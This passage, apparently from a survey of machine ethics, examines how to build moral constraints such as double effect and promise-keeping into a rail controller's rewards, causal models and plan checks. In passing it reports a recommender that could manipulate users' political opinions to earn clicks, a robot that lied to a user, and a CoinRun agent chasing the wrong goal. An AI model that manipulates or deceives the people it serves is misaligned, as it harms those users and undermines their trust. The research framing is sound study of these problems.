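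Absolute prohibitions show why they might. To restate an absolute constraint against lying, *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* has each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. If the controller gave infinite disvalue to using someone as a means, a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so would score minus infinity, the same as Block. Dreier's alternative is to give the prohibition lexicographic priority over everything else, but then a one-in-a-million difference in the risk of using someone as a means would outweigh any number of lives.

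The restated theory loses the original's explanation of why acts are wrong. W. D. Ross argued that if a broken promise is a bad thing, it is bad because breaking promises is wrong. On this view, the restated theory reverses the correct order by explaining the wrongness by the badness. Defenders such as Portmore reply that the restated theory has the order right, because reasons to act come from reasons to prefer one outcome to another.

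This dispute matters to an engineer as soon as the controller meets a new case. The Footian Procedure derives the ranking from verdicts people have already reached, so it can't supply a missing one. A follower of Quinn and a follower of Kamm both rank ordinary Block below Divert, and could agree on scores for those two plans. But they disagree about the cart heavy enough to stop the wagon by itself, and the agreed scores can't resolve that disagreement, so the designer has to go back to the reasons behind the ranking.

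### Moral views that resist restatement

Brown argues that some moral theories can't be restated as a ranking of outcomes, so "choose the best outcome" is not an empty instruction. He describes a theory by the options it permits in each situation, where a situation consists of an agent and a finite list of possible worlds to choose from. The theory is consequentialist if the options it permits in every situation are exactly the ones ranked highest on a single complete ranking of worlds. Brown proves that a theory is consequentialist in this sense if and only if it meets three conditions.

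| Condition | What it requires | A rule for the controller that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | Agents with the same options may choose the same ones | Never use anyone as a means yourself, even to stop another controller from using two people |
| No moral dilemmas | Some option is always permissible | Never accept any risk of a death |
| Dominance | If one option is permissible and another isn't, the second is never permissible while the first is available | Accept any plan within one expected death of the best |

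Dominance is the least obvious condition. Brown leaves chance aside, but expected deaths illustrate the condition just as well. When the controller has time for only one action, Divert has 1 expected death, the lowest available, and Brake has 1.5. Both are acceptable under the rule in the table. When there is also time to brake and then divert if the brake fails, that plan has 0.3 expected deaths. The limit drops to 1.3, so Divert is still acceptable but Brake isn't. No single ranking fits both situations, because it would have to tie Divert and Brake in the first and put Divert higher in the second.

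How much this matters depends on what the score is for. Brown objects to agent-relative rankings because they give up the idea of one thing, the good, that everybody ought to maximise. The designer of a single controller can accept that, since a reward function belongs to one agent anyway. The designer can also still score plans by expected deaths despite the dominance problem. But the controller can't simply maximise that score, so the designer would have to program it to accept any plan whose score is close enough to the best.

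Dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, are harder to accommodate. Dreier answers that theories which allow them are implausible. Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, like the engineer's cycle of Divert, Block and Brake, so that every option is outranked and therefore wrong. Brown doesn't accept circular rankings, and numerical scores can't represent them anyway. Some plan always has the highest score, or ties for it, and a maximising controller will carry it out even if its designer believes every available plan is wrong.

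### Scoring one step at a time

A reinforcement learning agent usually receives a reward at each step and tries to maximise the expected total, often with later rewards discounted. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising such a total. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined this hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learner, Bob, using only rewards. They restricted Alice to Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state) but on nothing earlier. Markov rewards are standard in the field, and rewards that depend on the whole history are difficult to learn because there are so many possible histories.

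Alice's task can take three forms. In the first, she picks a set of acceptable plans, where a plan assigns an action to every state. She might accept Divert and Brake and reject Wait and Block. The rewards must then give every acceptable plan a higher expected total than every unacceptable one, and in a stricter version the acceptable plans must also tie. In the second form, she gives a partial ordering of plans, and in the third, a partial ordering of histories of a fixed length. In both, the totals must match every comparison she makes. An ordering of histories is closest to the moral ordering discussed here because it can take account of how the agent reaches a goal.

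For each of the three forms, Abel and colleagues prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the result for sets of acceptable plans as if it held in every finite environment. That is too strong, because if an agent makes one choice between two actions and then stops, rewards can express every possible set of acceptable plans.

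Some failures are technicalities, as when two plans differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches, so no reward can separate them. The more interesting failures occur when what is right at one step depends on what the agent does at another. In a grid world, Alice might want Bob to pick any direction and always move that way. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable plans better than all the others, because the reward for going north from one square can't depend on whether Bob goes north from the next.

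### A promise that no step reward can express

Promises have this structure. Suppose an agent promises a seat to either A or B, then gives it to either A or B. The state records that it is time to hand over the seat, but not who was promised it. Let *p* and *q* be the rewards for promising the seat to A and to B, and let *x* and *y* be the rewards for giving it to A and to B.

| Promised to | Given to | Promise | Total reward |
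|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Kept | *p* + *x* |
| B | B | Kept | *q* + *y* |
| A | B | Broken | *p* + *y* |
| B | A | Broken | *q* + *x* |

We want both kept promises to score higher than both broken ones. If they did, the sum of the two kept totals would exceed the sum of the two broken totals. But both sums are *p* + *q* + *x* + *y*, so no choice of rewards can produce this ranking. Discounting the second step multiplies *x* and *y* by the same factor and leaves the two sums equal. Letting the reward depend on the next state doesn't help either, since both promises lead to the same state.

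The problem is in the second step. Keeping a promise to A scores higher only if *x* is greater than *y*, and keeping a promise to B scores higher only if *y* is greater than *x*, so no values of *x* and *y* work for both. Abel and colleagues' proof for histories has the same form, with two states, two actions and a requirement to use each action exactly once.

An agent with the wrong ranking may still behave well. If *p* and *x* are 1 and *q* and *y* are 0, the best history is to promise the seat to A and give it to A, which keeps the promise. But if somebody else makes the promises, the same agent will give every seat to A and break every promise made to B. The rail controller would have this problem if a signaller promised one of two track crews that their siding would stay clear, and the controller then had to send a wagon into one of the sidings with no record of which crew the signaller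 had spoken to.

Abel and colleagues checked how often such failures occur in small random environments, most with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable plans and tested whether a Markov reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable plans became less alike. The failures therefore aren't confined to specially constructed examples. But random sets aren't moral rankings, so we can't infer from these results how often a designer would run into the problem.

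### Finding a reward when there is one

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It treats the reward for each action in each state as an unknown. A history's total is a sum of these unknowns, so "this history ranks above that one" becomes a linear inequality. The algorithm then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, to look for rewards that satisfy every inequality by the largest possible margin. For the promise, two of the requirements are that *p* + *x* exceed *p* + *y* and that *q* + *y* exceed *q* + *x*, both by the same margin. Adding them shows that the margin can't be positive, so the algorithm reports that no suitable reward exists.

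For plans, the algorithm uses the expected number of times each plan takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. For a set of acceptable plans, it only has to compare them with the "fringe", the unacceptable plans that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. If the acceptable plans all score higher than the fringe, they also score higher than every other unacceptable plan.

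Abel and colleagues tried this in a small grid world with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. They chose two very cautious plans as acceptable and used the algorithm to design a reward for them. A standard learning program given this reward quickly learned one of the two plans. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour.

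The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the task, but the task may be enormous. With three actions and 20 states, there are about 3.5 billion plans to rank. Limiting the rewards to a fixed, finite set of values also makes the general problem NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward expressing it in all of them, so a reward that captures the moral ranking in one rail yard may not capture it in another.

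### Which rankings fit?

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* characterised the preferences that step rewards can represent. According to Abel and Ho's summary, a Markov reward can represent a preference over plans if and only if the preference satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. The four standard axioms alone exclude orderings with gaps.

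The fifth axiom is easiest to understand without discounting. In that case, it requires each first step to add the same value whatever comes after it. So for any first step and any two continuations, a coin toss between "the first step, then continuation 1" and "continuation 2 alone" must be exactly as good as a coin toss between "the first step, then continuation 2" and "continuation 1 alone".

Suppose the first step is promising the seat to A, and the continuations are giving it to A and giving it to B. The first coin toss leads either to a kept promise or to B getting the seat with no promise made. The second leads either to a broken promise or to A getting the seat with no promise made. Anyone who cares about promises, and doesn't otherwise mind who gets the seat, will prefer the first toss. Caring about promises therefore violates the axiom, unless the state's description of giving the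 seat changes once a promise has been made.

### Adding memory, and what it costs

The simplest repair is to change the state description by splitting "time to hand over the seat" into two states, one for each promise. The agent gets a reward of 1 for giving the seat to the person it was promised to and 0 for everything else, so the rewards total 1 when it keeps either promise and 0 when it breaks either one. This requires three decision states instead of two.

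The same repair works for any complete ordering of finitely many histories if the state records everything that has happened, because the designer can give the history's whole score as reward at the last step. Where outcomes are uncertain, the scores need the right sizes as well as the right order. Recording everything also requires many more states. An agent that makes 20 choices between two actions needs 20 decision states if the state only counts steps, but 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575 if it records every earlier choice.

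Most of that record is usually irrelevant. A reward machine is a small device that reads events as they occur and keeps just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), an agent in a simulated office earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three tasks in the right order, so the machine only has to track how far the agent has got. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that an agent can act optimally by looking only at the current pair of states, one from the environment and one from such a monitor. The number of possible pairs is the number of environment states times the number of monitor states, so a rail yard with 1,000 states and a monitor with three (no promise, promise to the north crew, promise to the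 south crew) would have 3,000.

Another option is to use several scores. *Consequentializing* describes a similar approach in ethics, "self/other utilitarianism", which uses two rankings and permits an act unless some alternative is better on both. This lets you give your last aspirin to a stranger with a milder headache than yours, since that is worse overall but better for other people. In reinforcement learning, *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of plans that assign one definite action to each state, some collection of Markov rewards can characterise that set.

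Two rewards are enough to handle the promise. The first is +1 for promising the seat to B and −1 for giving it to B, and the second has the opposite signs. Both totals are zero if the agent keeps its promise, and one of them is −1 if it doesn't, so the designer can require both totals to be at least zero. But if someone else makes the promise, the agent has to know the running totals before it hands over the seat, and those totals are a record of the promise.

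A designer can also have the agent learn its reward from comparisons between histories. In *RLAF* (2025), an automaton, a simple machine that tracks the order of events, makes these comparisons instead of people. *RLAF* proves that the agent's plan will be close to the best one for a goal that depends on history, provided that the comparisons are consistent, the agent explores enough and the learned reward can express the goal. This doesn't solve the problem with the promise, because the last condition assumes that the learned reward can depend on who was promised the seat. If it can't, more comparisons won't help.

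All these methods depend on what the designer chooses to record. Ordinary reward machines need a labelling function, which marks the events that matter, such as "the wagon hit an occupied cart". Labels like this are enough to penalise Block, but a list of events doesn't show whether the collision served as a means. A philosopher can define a comprehensive outcome to include that fact, whereas the controller's state includes it only if someone works it out from a causal model and adds it.

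## How can a program test the causal route of a plan?

A program can find out whether a death serves as a means by running the intervention test from the first section on a causal model. To reach a moral verdict, it also needs a number for how good or bad each event is. HERA, which Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel presented in 2017, applies this method to single actions. Dennis and Fisher give the formulas they used in Juno, a re-implementation of HERA.

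Let *F* be the mechanisms, which fix each consequence from its causes, and let *w* be the background facts together with the action taken. Then *a* is a but-for cause of *c*, written *a* ⇝ *c*, if

*F*, *w* ⊨ *a*,  *F*, *w* ⊨ *c*,  and  (*F*, *w*)[¬*a*] ⊨ ¬*c*.

The sign ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in the model on its left, and [¬*a*] means we have switched *a* from true to false. We can then write double effect as five conditions, where *u* is the moral value of an action or consequence.

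| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| The action isn't bad in itself | *u*(*a*) ≥ 0 |
| No intended consequence is bad | *u*(*c*) ≥ 0 for every intended *c* |
| Some intended consequence is good | *u*(*c*) > 0 for at least one intended *c* |
| Nothing bad is a means to something good | If *x* ⇝ *y* and *u*(*x*) < 0, then *u*(*y*) < 0 |
| The good outweighs the bad | The values of all consequences that occur add up to more than 0 |

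Suppose the five workers' survival is worth 5 and one worker's death is worth −1. The fourth condition forbids Block because the rescue depends on the collision. In Divert, the rescue doesn't depend on the siding worker's death, so the condition doesn't forbid it. Divert's total is 5 − 1 = 4, so it passes.

Small errors in the formulas can change these verdicts. Dennis and Fisher's wording of the second condition matches the table, but their formula requires every intended consequence to be worth more than zero. If the controller intends the wagon to enter the siding, which is neither good nor bad in itself, Divert satisfies the wording but fails the formula. The fourth formula is also stricter than its description, because it requires everything a bad event causes to be bad. If the siding worker's death set off an alarm with a value of zero, the formula would forbid Divert, although the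 alarm helps nobody.

Dennis and Fisher found a more serious surprise in a smart home whose program controlled the lights and could start an evacuation. Keeping people safe was worth 10, and having the lights on was worth −1 because it used electricity. When a fire broke out in the dark, people needed light to find their way out. This made having the lights on a bad means to a good end, so the program ruled out evacuating the house.

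The people who built Juno couldn't agree on what to do about this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards attaching the −1 to the electricity used, as a separate consequence of the lights being on. Using electricity isn't a means of escaping the fire, so the evacuation becomes permissible. But the same move excused Block in the closeness problem, where we gave the worker's death its own variable *K*, separate from the collision. A program that applies the formulas can't distinguish the sensible use of the move from the outrageous one. Dennis and Fisher conclude that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve a model, since few of them would have spotted the problem. They also recommend checking particular scenarios, such as whether the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or by night.

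### Checking a whole plan

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), extended these tests to plans with many steps. Judging each step alone can give the wrong answer. For example, a utilitarian program that rejected every step that made things worse would never make an early sacrifice for a larger benefit later.

The model contains the agent's actions and also events that happen at set times whatever the agent does, such as the trolley moving forward. Every action and every fact has a moral value, and a plan's score is the sum of the values of the facts that are true at the end. To find out what would have happened otherwise, the program deletes an action, or one effect of an action, and runs the plan again. If a later action has become impossible, the program skips it.

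They define six principles:

- **Deontological:** no action in the plan has a negative value.
- **Utilitarian:** no other final state within the agent's reach has a higher score.
- **Do no harm:** every bad fact at the end would still be true if the agent had left out any of its actions, in any combination.
- **Asimovian:** no alternative plan would have avoided any of the bad facts at the end.
- **Do no instrumental harm:** no bad fact at the end is a means to the goal. A fact is a means if the plan reaches the goal but would miss it if we deleted that fact from the effects of some of the actions.
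- **Double effect:** the plan satisfies the deontological principle and does no instrumental harm, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and its final score is above zero.

For the controller, we can assign 1 to each person who survives and −1 to each who dies, including the worker in the siding and the worker in the cart. The goal is for the five to live. Lindner and colleagues treat pushing a man off a footbridge as bad in itself, so we can give pushing the occupied cart a value of −1 and the other actions 0. We again count the crash and the death of the worker in the cart as one event. Their model doesn't represent chance, so we need to run Brake twice, once with the brake working and once with it failing.

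| Principle | Wait | Divert | Block | Brake, if it works | Brake, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | −3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | −3 |
| Deontological | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Utilitarian | Forbidden | Permitted only if the brake would fail | Permitted only if the brake would fail | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do no harm | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
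| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |

Do no harm permits Wait because the plan contains no action to leave out. The Asimovian principle forbids Wait, but if the brake would fail, it also forbids the other three plans. Only double effect permits Divert and forbids both Wait and Block, which is the pattern many people find intuitive. Block violates double effect in two ways, because pushing the cart is bad in itself and because the death is a means.

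Double effect forbids Wait only because of its score, and that score depends on which people the model includes. Adding four track workers who were never in danger would raise every plan's score by 4. Wait would then score 1 and become permissible, although the same five people die. Comparing each plan's score with that of a baseline, such as doing nothing, would be safer, but Wait would then be its own baseline, and we'd have to decide whether a plan that only matches the baseline is permissible.

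The two columns for Brake are also a problem for a controller that has to choose before it knows which one applies. If a plan must be permissible however things turn out, double effect forbids Brake. If we average the scores first, Brake gets 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × −3 = 4, which is above zero, and double effect permits it. The six principles don't specify which method to use.

These tests score only the final state, so they also do not count any suffering that is over by then. They would give the same result for the quick and the slow rescue from the water. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the modeller to add a fact such as "this person has been harmed", which becomes true when the harm happens and stays true.

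### How hard are the checks?

The deontological check is easy because the program has to look at each action only once. For the do-no-harm principle, it may have to consider every combination of actions that the agent could leave out. A plan with 30 actions has 2³⁰ combinations, or just over a billion. The program can prove that the plan is forbidden by finding one combination whose omission avoids the harm, but it has to rule out every combination to prove that the plan is permitted.

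Lindner and colleagues prove that this problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a plan. Each of the plan's first actions makes one of the puzzle's variables true, and leaving out that action keeps the variable false. The agent can avoid the harm only by leaving out actions so that the variables' resulting values solve the puzzle. A fast check for harm would therefore also solve such puzzles quickly. The checks for instrumental harm and double effect are equally hard.

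The utilitarian and Asimovian checks are PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe that such problems are harder still. To confirm that a plan is the best available, the program has to determine what every other plan could achieve, which is as hard as planning itself. This difficulty doesn't arise for the rail controller, whose plans have at most one action. The results also describe the worst case, so many long plans may still be easy to check.

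### When two causes are each enough

The definition of a means includes the phrase "some of the actions" because Lindner and colleagues noticed a problem with the but-for test. Suppose a plan lights a room with both an electric lamp and a candle so that someone can see an object. The object stays visible if we remove the light from either one, so we have to remove both to see that the light matters. But removing every occurrence of an effect doesn't always work. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing one press changes whether the lamp ends up on, while removing both doesn't. The program therefore has to try every combination of removals.

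This works when both causes belong to the same plan. Suppose instead that a second controller also sends a wagon into the siding. The two wagons hit the worker at the same instant, and either would have killed him. He would have died even if our controller hadn't diverted its wagon. By the but-for test, neither controller caused his death, so the do-no-harm principle now permits Divert.

Sarmiento and colleagues point out that such cases are common outside philosophy. In their example, one factory makes loudspeakers and another makes life-saving medicines. Both start production at the same time, and the waste water from either is enough to pollute a lake beyond what the village's water plant can treat. The villagers lose their drinking water, but under the but-for test neither factory counts as a cause.

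Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause handles this better. In the version that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, a set of events is a cause of an effect if it meets three conditions. First, the events and the effect all happened. Second, the effect would not have happened if we had changed those events while holding some other variables (possibly none) at their actual values. Third, no smaller set of those events meets the first two conditions.

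Let *D* = 1 if our controller diverts its wagon, *E* = 1 if the other controller sends one, and *S* = 1 if the worker dies. Either wagon is enough to kill the worker, so *S* = max(*D*, *E*). Changing *D* alone to 0 leaves *S* at 1, whatever else we hold fixed, but changing both *D* and *E* to 0 saves the worker. The two decisions together are therefore a cause, and each is "part of a cause".

Holding variables fixed matters when one cause is a backup for another. Suppose the second controller sends its wagon only if ours doesn't divert, so that *E* = 1 − *D*. Our controller diverts and the other does nothing. Under the but-for test, diverting is again not a cause of the worker's death, because the other wagon would have killed him anyway. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, we hold *E* at its actual value of 0 and change *D* to 0. The worker would then live, so diverting was a cause of his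 death.

Sarmiento and colleagues object that this test relies on an impossible situation, because it requires supposing that neither wagon comes when, according to the equations, one of the two always does. They quote Halpern admitting in 2018 that such suppositions are inconsistent with the equations. They prefer a test that the legal scholar Richard Wright developed for questions of liability. Under this test, an event is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the result.

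The pollution case has two sufficient sets. One contains the loudspeaker factory's waste, and the other contains the medicine factory's waste and the fact that its treatment plant was broken. The program traces the villagers' loss back through the failure of the water plant and the discharge into the lake to the decisions to start production. It identifies both factories as causes. If the loudspeaker factory had started a few hours earlier and polluted the lake by itself, it would be the only cause.

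The program can do this because it works with a sequence of states and events, so it can determine which conditions were in place when each event occurred. It doesn't handle chance or anything that bears on responsibility but not on causation, such as the fact that one factory was making medicine. In the case of the two wagons, both definitions connect each controller to the death, so a designer who only wants that result doesn't have to choose between the two definitions.

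Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, also trace causes through a sequence of events, but they bring "what if" questions back afterwards. Their program first follows the chain from each choice to its results. It then simulates the alternatives and asks four questions about each link:

- Would the result have been different if the agent had chosen differently and everyone else had acted the same?
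- Was this choice the only way the result could have come about?
- Would the result have been unavoidable without this choice?
- Did this choice make the result unavoidable?

If the second wagon is already on its way and nobody can stop it, diverting still causes the worker's death, but the answer to the third question is yes because the worker would have died anyway. This tends to reduce the controller's responsibility, though Berreby and colleagues don't think it always should. A driver who hits someone crossing a motorway may deserve less blame if the next car would certainly have hit them, but a gangster can't excuse a murder by saying that another member of the gang would have done it.

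They also treat failing to act as an event that has effects. When the controller waits, the failure to switch the points causes the wagon to stay on the line. Wait is therefore a cause of five deaths, although the do-no-harm check flagged no action in it. The program distinguishes causing an automatic event from enabling someone's choice. If the controller unlocked the cart and a passer-by pushed it, the controller would have enabled the push, and the passer-by would have caused the death.

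### Degrees of blame

So far an event either is a cause or isn't. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1, which depends on how much difference the agent could have expected to make. Take a bad outcome φ, the action *a* that the agent chose and an alternative *a*′. Their starting point is how much more likely the chosen action made the outcome:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ given *a*) − Pr(φ given *a*′)).

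They reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more, because we don't usually blame people for failing to give up their lives for a stranger. If *c* is the cost of an action and *N* is a number larger than any of the costs, the degree of blameworthiness relative to *a*′ is

δ × (*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*.

A larger *N* makes costs count for less. The overall degree is the highest figure for any alternative.

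Suppose the controller signals the brake, and φ is the death of the five. They die with probability 0.3 under Brake and 0 under Divert, so δ is 0.3. If diverting would damage the points, at a cost of 2, and *N* is 10, the degree of blame relative to Divert is 0.3 × (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.24. We also have to compare Brake with Block, which is certain to save the five too. If pushing the cart has a cost of 0, the degree relative to Block is 0.3, and this higher figure becomes the overall degree. The controller is therefore more to blame because it could have pushed an occupied cart into the wagon's way. A designer who thinks Block is forbidden should remove it from the alternatives before doing the calculation.

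We can't tell from these figures which plan is best, because each figure applies to only one outcome. Divert has the fewest expected deaths, but its degree for the death in the siding is 1 because that worker would have lived under any other plan.

The probabilities can differ from the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings. He thinks the drug is safe, but we should judge him by the probability he would have had if he had read the warnings. A controller that ignored the brake's maintenance record should be judged the same way.

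With two wagons, blame can fall to zero. If our controller is certain that the other wagon will kill the worker, δ is zero for Divert, even though diverting is part of the cause. If it puts the chance at 0.9, δ is 0.1. The other controller can reason in the same way, so each may have almost no blame for a death that they could easily have prevented together. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same result, which they call disconcerting, in an example where fishermen empty a sea, each expecting the others to overfish anyway. They suggest treating the group as one agent, whose blame would be close to 1, but they leave open how to divide that blame among its members.

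### What did the agent intend?

The principle of double effect also depends on what the agent intends. HERA takes this as an input, while Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner infer it from what the agent values. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if, without that effect, it would have had no reason to act.

To test this for Divert, compare it with waiting. Suppose the siding worker will die whatever the controller does. Diverting is still better than waiting, because it saves the five, so the controller doesn't intend the worker's death. Now suppose the five will live whatever it does. There is no longer any reason to divert, so their survival is what the controller intends. In Block, suppose the collision with the cart will happen even if the controller waits. The five are then safe without the push, so the controller intends the collision. (Whether it also intends the death again depends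 on whether the crash and the death are separate variables.)

The intention a program finds can depend on which alternatives it compares. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who can either save Tom and Jim and ruin his new shoes, or save George and keep them clean. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, so he saves George. If we compare his choice with doing nothing, he seems to intend only to save George. Comparing it with saving Tom and Jim reveals his concern for his shoes. They therefore suggest including the morally expected action among the alternatives.

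In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in the next step of this definition. After identifying which variable an agent intends to affect, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take the agent to intend the best value that variable might have. Ward and colleagues describe a program that recommends videos and scores points for viewing time. Some users fall asleep with the app running, which gives the program its highest score. The older definition implies that the program intends people to watch only when they fall asleep, which it can't influence, and not when its recommendations lead them to watch.

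Ward and colleagues instead ask about particular outcomes in particular circumstances. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it under some other action would make that action just as good as the one it chose. They look for the smallest set of outcomes that passes this test when several together give the agent its reason. They prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes something, its decision is an actual cause of it in the agent's own model of the world. So if a wagon sometimes derails harmlessly by itself, a controller that signals the brake doesn't intentionally save anyone on those occasions.

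A learned system's values and beliefs are hard to read off directly, so Ward and colleagues add a test of behaviour. An observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes its behaviour. This could distinguish the two controllers from earlier that both switch the points, one to save the five and the other to kill the siding worker. In a simulation where that worker is certain to die anyway, the first would still switch the points, but the second would no longer have a reason to. If the second stopped, we would know its aim without having seen its program.

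They apply the test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When they put a coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end, so it hadn't been running there for the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed course.

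They also try the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. The test implies that GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance. In another case, GPT-4 translated a French text on making explosives, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make them. Taken at face value, this result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence alerted it to what the text was about.

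The test is exact only for an agent that always makes the best choice, however its surroundings change, and never switches plans without something to gain. GPT-4 isn't such an agent. The test also requires checking every smaller set of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues say isn't feasible in practice for the CoinRun agents.

### Deriving reasons from a causal model

All of these programs check a plan that somebody has already proposed. *Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment* (Muskalla, 2025) uses a causal model to work out what an agent has reason to do. Its "causal normative model" adds rules to an ordinary causal model, and each rule links an event to an action that the event gives a reason for. Listing every rule by hand would take too long, so Muskalla shows how to derive some of them from others.

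In his example, a dam shows signs of weakness, and if it bursts, it will endanger the villagers below. The designer has supplied only the rule that villagers in danger are a reason to rescue them. An agent with that rule alone would wait until the dam had burst. Three conditions together allow it to conclude that the weakness is a reason to repair the dam:

- The weakness is an actual cause of the danger, by the Halpern–Pearl definition.
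- Repairing the dam would prevent the danger. Without this condition, the weakness would be an equally good reason to go fishing.
- The action in the original rule aims to end the danger. A rule that cars should slow down near children fails here, since slowing down doesn't make the children go away. Otherwise a self-driving car would have a reason to keep children away from roads.

A rail controller could start from the rule that injured workers are a reason to treat their injuries, and derive that a runaway wagon is a reason to switch the points. But the three conditions don't depend on how the new action prevents the harm. Pushing the occupied cart would also prevent the five workers' injuries, so the controller would derive a reason for Block as well. Having a reason for Block is compatible with rejecting it, because Muskalla allows other reasons to outweigh a derived one. But he leaves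 weighing reasons and handling uncertainty to future work, so for now the controller would need a test such as double effect to reject Block.

### From a verdict to a ranking

A permissibility check sorts plans into two groups but doesn't rank the plans within each group. Double effect permits both Divert and a Brake that works, although Divert kills a worker and the Brake kills nobody. It also forbids both Wait and Block without ranking them, and a controller with no other plans would need a ranking to choose between them.

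The work on contrastive explanations by Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, which featured the robot that lied to get Frank to exercise, shows how much users can learn by comparing such verdicts. A user might ask the controller why it plans to divert the cart and not push it. Under double effect, the explanation could be that pushing the cart is bad in itself and uses a death as a means, and that neither is true of switching the points. Under the utilitarian principle, there would be no difference between the two plans. If the user asked under double effect why the controller didn't signal a brake that was sure to work, the only explanation would be that both plans were permissible, so the user would learn more from their scores of 5 and 7.

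One way to rank plans is to rank the principles they might violate. In earlier work on uncrewed aircraft, Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues ordered ethical principles by how bad violating each one would be. According to Lindner and colleagues, the method then compares plans by their worst violations. Suppose the controller's designer decides that using a death as a means is worst, followed by letting the five die and then by killing someone as a side effect. A Brake that works ranks highest because it violates nothing. Divert comes second, Wait and a Brake that fails tie for third, and Block comes last.

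This ranking takes account of the causal route and still gives an answer when every plan violates something. It is also very rigid because only the worst violation counts, so Wait would rank above Block even if five thousand people were on the line. The designer could avoid this by giving each violation a numerical penalty and adding up the penalties, as in the constraint theory. The program would then need the causal test to find the violations and a person's moral judgement to set the penalties.

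## Can a learning agent be trained to avoid harmful routes?

The programs in the last section check plans that somebody has already proposed, whereas a reinforcement learning agent finds its own plans by trial and error. If the rail controller learned this way and its score fell by one for each death, it would come to value Divert and Block equally, and it would choose Block whenever the points were out of order. To prevent this, the designer can make the score the agent learns to maximise depend on how a result comes about.

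### Ignoring benefits gained through a person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) deals with "delicate" state, meaning parts of the world that are hard to specify a reward for and that deliberate interference could easily make worse. Political opinions are an example. It may be inappropriate for the designers of a news recommender to rank their users' opinions, but a recommender rewarded for each click could get more clicks by making those opinions more predictable. Leaving opinions out of the reward doesn't remove this incentive, because opinions influence clicks.

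Their solution is to score each action as though it had no effect on the delicate state. Let *a* be the action, *ā* a default action and *Z* the delicate state. Then

score(*a*) = *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)),

where *U* is the total reward and *Z*(*ā*) is the condition the delicate state would have been in under the default action. This is a path-specific effect, the part of an action's effect that travels along chosen routes in a causal model while the other routes keep their baseline values. Changing *Z* can't raise the score, so the agent has no incentive to change it.

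Suppose the controller's delicate state is what happens to the two lone workers (*S* and *C* in the diagram from the first section) and the default is Wait. Neither worker dies under Wait, so the calculation sets both variables to 0 for every plan before counting deaths. With *C* set to 0, Block no longer saves the five and scores −5, the same as Wait. Divert still saves the five with *S* set to 0, so it scores 0, as if nobody had died. Brake doesn't involve either worker and keeps its score of −1.5.

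A controller trained on these scores has no reason to push the cart. But it would choose Divert, which kills a man whose death is not counted in its score. The method removes the incentive to use someone but not the danger of harming them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying the method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. The man in the siding does not meet this condition, because Divert kills him without being aimed at him. They suggest that political opinions might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and are subject to many competing influences.

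A death isn't hard to score, however, so the designer could count both lone workers' deaths and block only the route from the collision to the rescue. The general definition of a path-specific objective allows any choice of routes. Divert would then score −1. Block would score −6, because the worker in the cart dies and the rescue of the five no longer counts.

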